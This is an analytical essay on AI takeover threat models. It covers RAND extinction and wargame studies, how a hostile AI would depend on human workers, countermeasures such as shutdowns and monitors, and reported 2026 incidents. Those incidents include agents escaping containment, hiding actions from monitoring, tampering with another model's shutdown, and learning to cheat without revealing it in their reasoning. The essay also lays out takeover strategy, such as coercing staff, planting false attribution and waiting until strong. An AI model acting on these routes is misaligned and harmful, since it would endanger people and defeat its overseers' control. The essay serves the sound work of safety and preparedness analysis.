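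The researchers couldn't determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out either. A very high death rate would not be enough by itself. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a pathogen that killed 99.99% of them would leave

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000

people alive. Vermeer gives the figure as more than 800,000 and says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, the pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity, including communities that had isolated themselves as soon as they heard about it. An AI would therefore need to take further action after most people had died. By that time, the researchers write in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost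 certainly shut down".

Malicious geoengineering, in which somebody deliberately overheats the planet with gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, came closest to refuting the researchers' hypothesis. They called it a true extinction threat, but it was unclear to them how an AI would play a key part, since somebody would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide both its purpose and its effects.

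They concluded that an AI would need four capabilities in any of these scenarios, and that it would fail if it lacked even one:

- it would have to adopt extinction as an objective;
- it would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- it would have to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing;
- it would have to keep operating without people to maintain it.

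The last two are hard to combine. An AI that relied on human helpers would have to replace them just as their deaths were shutting down its power supply. This problem doesn't depend on which weapon the AI uses, so it is the most general part of the study. Even if a superintelligence invented a fourth method of killing people, it would still need a way to run the power stations afterwards.

The researchers do not dismiss the risk. They note that an AI might combine several methods, and that people who survived a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Vermeer also thinks it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

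### Control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on such dangers, replied that the RAND researchers had applied the wrong test. It argued that an AI that wanted everyone dead could take control first and then kill people by any means and at any pace, so it would not have to kill them all at once while they could still resist. The organisation also objected that three people can't list every method open to a superintelligence. That is true, but it doesn't show whether any unlisted method would work.

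The Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 as an example of how few deaths control may require. The bombing killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or about one in 8,000, and the Netherlands then surrendered. But that figure leaves out most of the force Germany used. Its army had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days, and several thousand soldiers and civilians died in the whole campaign. Germany could also threaten to bomb the next city in the same way. A hostile AI would need forces or threats that people found equally convincing.

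But the reply is right about the order of events. Conquerors have seldom killed most of the people they conquered, and have usually wanted them back at work. An AI that needed the power stations to keep running would have the same reason to keep the staff alive. People might keep living in the same houses and working for the same companies while the AI made all the important decisions.

Dependence then mainly affects the timing of a takeover. If S is how long the AI's machines can run without human work, and R is how long it would take to build something that can do the work instead, the AI can afford to lose people's labour only when

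S > R

At present, an AI that relies on the public grid could probably run for only days without people, and it would need at least several years to replace their work. An AI that killed or drove away its maintainers now would destroy itself. If it kept them at work, it could prepare to run longer without them by stockpiling spare parts and building its own power supply, and it could replace them sooner by building robots, though people would do most of the construction.

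An AI with some sense of its own interests would also have to avoid many kinds of violence on its way to power. A nuclear war or a collapse of the electricity grid could destroy what it needed to run, and even a conventional war over Taiwan could cut off its supply of new chips. A takeover that left industry intact would have to rely more on threats, bargains and control of existing institutions. Those methods need many more people to cooperate than a single destructive attack would, and any of those people could reveal the plan. Dependence therefore removes some of the quickest ways to attempt a takeover, though it doesn't make one impossible.

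These constraints should loosen as industry automates. The federation expects factories to install 806,000 industrial robots in 2029, and factory owners will do this to save money, whether or not any AI wants them to. An AI in no danger of being replaced soon could wait for these robots, or make itself useful by helping companies automate faster. A superintelligence could presumably reduce R by designing better robots and factories, but building and testing them would still take time.

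In time, the AI might need no human labour at all. That would end Bales's "Goldilocks zone", in which an AI is strong enough to dominate people but still has a use for them. People would lose their best bargaining position, and a takeover they had survived could then most easily turn into extinction, because the AI could kill them without losing its electricity. Extinction wouldn't be inevitable, since an AI might have no reason to kill people who posed no threat to it.

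### Workers who can refuse

Until an AI reached that point, it would depend on workers who could strike, sabotage its equipment or do their jobs badly. The Netherlands is useful here too because its German occupation lasted five years. Most Dutch officials, police and railway workers kept working under an occupier they disliked, and the railways carried Jews on the first part of the journey to the death camps. In February 1941, workers in and around Amsterdam went on strike against the persecution of Jews, but the Germans broke it within days.

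In September 1944, after Allied troops had reached the Netherlands, the Dutch government in exile called a railway strike that about 30,000 workers joined. An underground fund paid their wages, and they stayed out until the liberation. The Germans brought in their own railwaymen to run the trains they needed, and retaliated by blocking food shipments, which contributed to a famine that killed about 20,000 people.

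For four years, the occupiers got most of what they wanted from the railways. The long strike came when workers expected rescue and had somebody to pay them. When Germans in the Ruhr refused to work for French and Belgian occupiers in 1923, their government supported them by printing money, but it gave up after eight months, when its currency had collapsed. After a worldwide takeover, there might be no free government to call a strike and no army coming to help. An AI that controlled banks and food supplies could also starve strikers much sooner than they could shut it down.

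In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman compared several occupations of this kind and found that ruthless conquerors can extract a great deal from modern industrial societies. But those conquerors all had their own people. The Germans could send railwaymen to replace the strikers, and soldiers to guard them. An AI without capable robots would have to find other local people to do both jobs, and they could refuse too. So workers would have more power over an AI in this position than they had over a human occupier.

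The AI would have an advantage in surveillance. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989, or one for every 180 citizens, and still relied on informers for much of its surveillance. By the earlier estimate, a copy of an AI costs about $3,200 a year to run, so the AI could assign a copy to watch each of 300 workers at a data centre for about $1 million a year. The copies could read the workers' messages and follow them on camera without getting bored the way human guards do.

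Even so, somebody would probably get through. If each of the 300 had a 1% chance of committing sabotage in a given year and acted independently, the chance of at least one act would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If each of 300 workers had a 0.1% chance of committing sabotage, the chance that at least one would do so is about 26%. One act might not matter much, because an AI with a hundred data centres would lose only 1% of its capacity if a saboteur destroyed one of them. Workers could do more damage at the few places that everything else depends on, such as grid control rooms and the leading chip factories. The AI would watch those places most closely, because it couldn't spread them over a hundred sites.

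Sabotage is also hard to tell from bad luck. A technician can report that a pump failed despite his best efforts, and an AI that relies on cameras and sensors may not be able to prove otherwise. A superintelligence would know more about pumps than he does and might notice that his fail more often than other technicians' pumps. A human-level AI might suspect the workers but would be unable to make the repairs itself.

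Striking would hurt the workers themselves. A grid operator who cut off the AI's power might also cut off hospitals, water pumps and her own family. But if the AI had built private power stations to protect itself from the public, its opponents could attack those without harming anyone else. Workers would also have to know that others would join them, and few would expect that once most people believed the AI was in charge. Some might never realise they were working for the AI, because an ordinary company would still employ them and pay them on time.

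An AI that forced people to work for it wouldn't need perfect obedience. Soviet workers joked that they pretended to work while the state pretended to pay them, yet the Soviet Union lasted 69 years. How much bad work an AI could tolerate would depend on what it needed. A power station can keep running despite a good deal of carelessness, but slight contamination in a chip factory can ruin weeks of production. An AI might therefore be able to force people to keep its existing machines running long before it could force them to make new ones.

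## Whether people would notice in time and could stop it

People have a much better chance of stopping a hostile AI before it controls their employers and food supply than afterwards. But they can resist early only if they realise an AI is attacking them and have a way to stop it that does less harm than the attack.

### Working out who is attacking

RAND simulated such an attack in a crisis game called "Robot Insurgency", played by American officials and analysts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs in which a total of 50 players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and eleven of those played in the same run.

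In the first turn, the players heard that a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

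The players favoured very different responses depending on whom they blamed. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and mobilised quickly to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. Against terrorists, they would have wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they would have needed China's help at once to lock down networks before the AI spread further. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications.

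A hostile AI could exploit this by planting evidence that pointed to a rival state. How easily it fooled investigators would depend partly on what they expected beforehand. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if an AI did it

Suppose investigators assume that a rogue AI is behind one in a hundred such attacks, and then find evidence that is ten times more likely if an AI did it. They should now put the chance that an AI did it at only about 9%. If they start from one in ten, the same evidence brings them to 53%. After the break-ins of 2026, investigators would presumably suspect an AI sooner than they would have in 2025. But a state could exploit that suspicion by blaming its own attack on a runaway AI.

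Many players thought the United States couldn't respond well with what it had. They wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, a list of the infrastructure most at risk, and a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. They also asked for backups of systems such as finance and food, communications that a rogue AI couldn't compromise, and a back channel to China. Much of this depends on private companies, which own the networks and employ most of the AI specialists. In two of the runs, players disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous, because the civilians might also destroy some that were needed for the recovery.

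The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread around the world, so the game can't show how likely that is. The assumption also explains some of the players' pessimism, since many thought the AI had spread too far for any response to work. The game also told players who was responsible after a week, whereas OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents, even though it had the agents' records. Rich Girven of RAND says that games in this series, which had run 52 times with nine scenarios, are meant to prepare people, not to predict anything. The clash between the three responses is useful for that purpose, because a government would face it if the scenario happened, however unlikely the scenario was beforehand.

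### Switching off a building or the internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide and threatens humanity. One is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing sites may be especially well shielded.

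Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land, the United States would need

15,000,000 km² / 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

with pauses of unknown length between them while the atmosphere recovered. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and fire back. People would also lose their own power grids and computers, while an AI with shielded robots or backups might recover.

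Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate. The United States could try to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that direct data, but most of those companies are probably based abroad. Switching off the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, might be easier because nine of their twelve operators are American. However, stored copies of its records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and the AI could use numerical addresses directly.

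Physically disconnecting the network would be more thorough. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But the world has more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as private lines and satellites, so some traffic would still get through. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and delete its copies without using the internet.

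Vermeer considers specialised AI relatively more promising, though highly speculative. Programs he calls "digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines running the hostile AI and use up its computing power. "Hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the hostile AI's copies. To compete, a hunter/killer might need as much independence as its target, and people might then lose control of it too. But its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, which would be a big advantage over a hostile AI that had to find machines to hijack.

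None of the three options looks reliable. But Vermeer deliberately considered only measures the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, which excluded local ones such as cutting power to data centres. He also assumed an AI that could survive without human maintenance, which no AI could do for long in 2026. His paper therefore shows how bad the options become once people have missed every earlier chance to act.

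Acting early is much easier because advanced chips are concentrated in a few places. By the earlier estimates, 8 million copies would need about 160,000 of the best chips and draw around 320 megawatts, a third of what one of the largest data centres uses. An AI with that many copies would probably run most of them in a few buildings with known owners, who could cut the power within minutes.

To survive a shutdown, the AI would have to scatter its copies beforehand, and the scattered copies could do very little. If an AI with 8 million copies were left with only the two million hijacked television boxes from the earlier example, it would lose 99.9% of its capacity.

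Rented servers would suit a hiding AI better, because a customer renting enough to run a thousand copies would look like any other small customer. People would therefore need to know who is renting advanced chips as well as where the big data centres are. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends, partly for this reason, that governments and companies share more information, including what they learn from tracking computing power.

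Somebody also has to decide to shut the system down. A manager who shuts down a data centre will certainly lose money and cut off customers, and will get the blame if the alarm was false. If he leaves it running and the alarm was real, everyone shares the loss, so he is likely to wait for stronger evidence than the public would want. A clear rule made in advance would help, but Somani and colleagues found no agreed threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

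### Safeguards that buy time

Some defences should hold even against a much cleverer opponent, at least for a while. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. Their strongest example is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Without the key, no amount of computing can decode the message, because every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well.

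An AI would then have to steal the key or persuade somebody to hand it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest making persuasion harder by requiring several people to agree. If an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of three people, and their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading all three is

0.1³ = 0.001

or one in a thousand. They don't claim that such defences are perfect. They expect them to slow an attacker down and make it easier to detect.

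*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to their work, points out that people have already beaten several of these safeguards. For example, the Stuxnet malware, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached computers that had no connection to the internet. The reply also objects that installing and testing such defences everywhere may take years. To take over, an AI might only need to get past them once, kill perhaps 1% of humanity and frighten the rest into obedience.

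The objection about scale is a good one. If a thousand dangerous sites each relied on three people in this way, an AI that tried them all would have a 63% chance of getting into at least one. But nearly a thousand people would have refused it, and many would presumably have reported it. So the extra approvals protect people mainly if someone collects the reports and recognises the pattern. They would be less useful if the AI found a method that worked on almost everyone, or if it attacked all the sites within an hour.

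### Other AIs as opponents

Other AIs might also help people stop a hostile one. Several companies and states have strong models, and an AI seeking total control would threaten those models' goals as well as people's. Weaker states often join forces against the strongest one for a similar reason. If no AI had much of a lead, the others could detect its intrusions, fix the security flaws it used and outnumber its copies.

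Karnofsky replies that the AIs might side with one another instead, because people would be in the way of all of them. Even if the AIs remained rivals, the balance between them might not protect anyone else. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept one another in check in the 18th century, but they also divided Poland among themselves in three rounds, and by 1795 no Polish state was left. People could be in Poland's position if the AIs found it easier to share the world than to fight over it.

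However, AIs would need a reason to trust each other before they could make such a deal. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* draws on an argument by Kokotajlo and others that a hostile AI would have trouble trusting even its own successor. If it designed one, it would have to solve the alignment problem in secret to make sure the successor shared its goals. In the essay's scenario, the AI decides this is too risky and flees from its developer. An AI in that position would have even less reason to trust a rival company's model.

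Every model that learned of a plan could also report it. If models from ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 65%. But developers train their models on similar data and in similar ways. If the models all made the same choice, the chance would be 10%.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents based on two different OpenAI models used the same message board, and if any of them tried to warn the staff, the warning didn't reach them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2026 that models from several developers sometimes inflated another model's test score or tampered with its shutdown, though nobody had told them to protect it. The Berkeley tests were staged, and it isn't clear why the models did this.

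Models have also been good at catching each other. OpenAI found in 2025 that a weaker model could read a stronger model's written reasoning and tell when the stronger one was cheating on programming tasks. But when the researchers penalised the stronger model for reasoning that the weaker one flagged, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention. Models can be useful monitors, but people would be safer using monitors from a different developer than copies of the model being monitored. They would also need to check the monitors' reports, since a monitor that was helping the hostile AI would report that everything was fine.

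### How institutions reacted in 2026

Companies took some costly precautions after the incidents of 2026. Following the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them got limited internet access through a configuration error. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

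According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, less than two weeks after the September incident. Even in this short pause, the company barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's defences, which the company fixed, and a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

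It was still unclear whether the defences were good enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, announced that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. OpenAI was still checking its models' past activity, and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

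Governments mostly made promises. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A few days earlier, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology.

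This is close to the back channel that RAND's players wanted in 2025. But on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It was also unclear what would count as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if American AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese systems, Washington would have to convince Beijing that it had not sent them.

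The US and China's record with hotlines isn't encouraging. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* recalls that China suspended one in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have made little use of it. If a government closes a channel when it is angry, the channel may already be closed when an AI incident begins. Even so, a channel whose staff know each other could save days in a crisis like the one in RAND's game, where the players had to decide whether China was an enemy or a partner.

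When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If armed forces kept to this, a hostile AI would find it harder to start a major attack with their weapons, though it could still deceive the person approving it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation at the same meeting, so binding international rules looked unlikely for the time being.

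### Learning from small failures or getting used to them

Small failures can make people safer if they lead to lasting repairs, but they can also teach people that failures are normal. Engineers found that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters on several flights. Every shuttle returned safely, so NASA's managers came to accept the damage. In 1986 a seal failed, and Challenger broke apart with seven people on board. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the "normalisation of deviance".

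Airlines have a much better record of learning from failures. In many countries, an independent body has to investigate serious accidents and publish its findings, and regulators can ground a type of aircraft until it is fixed. OpenAI adopted part of this system in 2026, when it let outside investigators study the Hugging Face attack. But it decided for itself when to resume training, without needing a regulator to approve the repairs. Its agents also escaped twice in three months through different security flaws, which suggests that fixing each flaw after an escape isn't enough.

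Staff who see many false alarms get used to dismissing them, and may dismiss a real one too. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitoring flags one harmless session in 10,000. If one session a month is dangerous, the staff will see about 3,000 false alarms for every real one. OpenAI's staff had looked into an alert about the agents in June and let the test continue.

Vague definitions could have the same effect on governments. Stix and colleagues warn that without a usable definition of loss of control, people may keep "crying wolf" over minor failures and miss the early signs of a serious one. Officials who hear every deleted database called a loss of control may stop listening, but if they wait for an incident that fits the strictest definition, it will be too late to respond.

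The repairs made in 2026 would also hinder a hostile AI, since it would need internet access and a way for its copies to communicate, as did the agents that were trying to pass a test. But if it was patient, it would cause no incidents while it was still weak enough to stop. People would have to design their defences from the failures of agents with much smaller aims, and maintain them through long periods when nothing seemed wrong.
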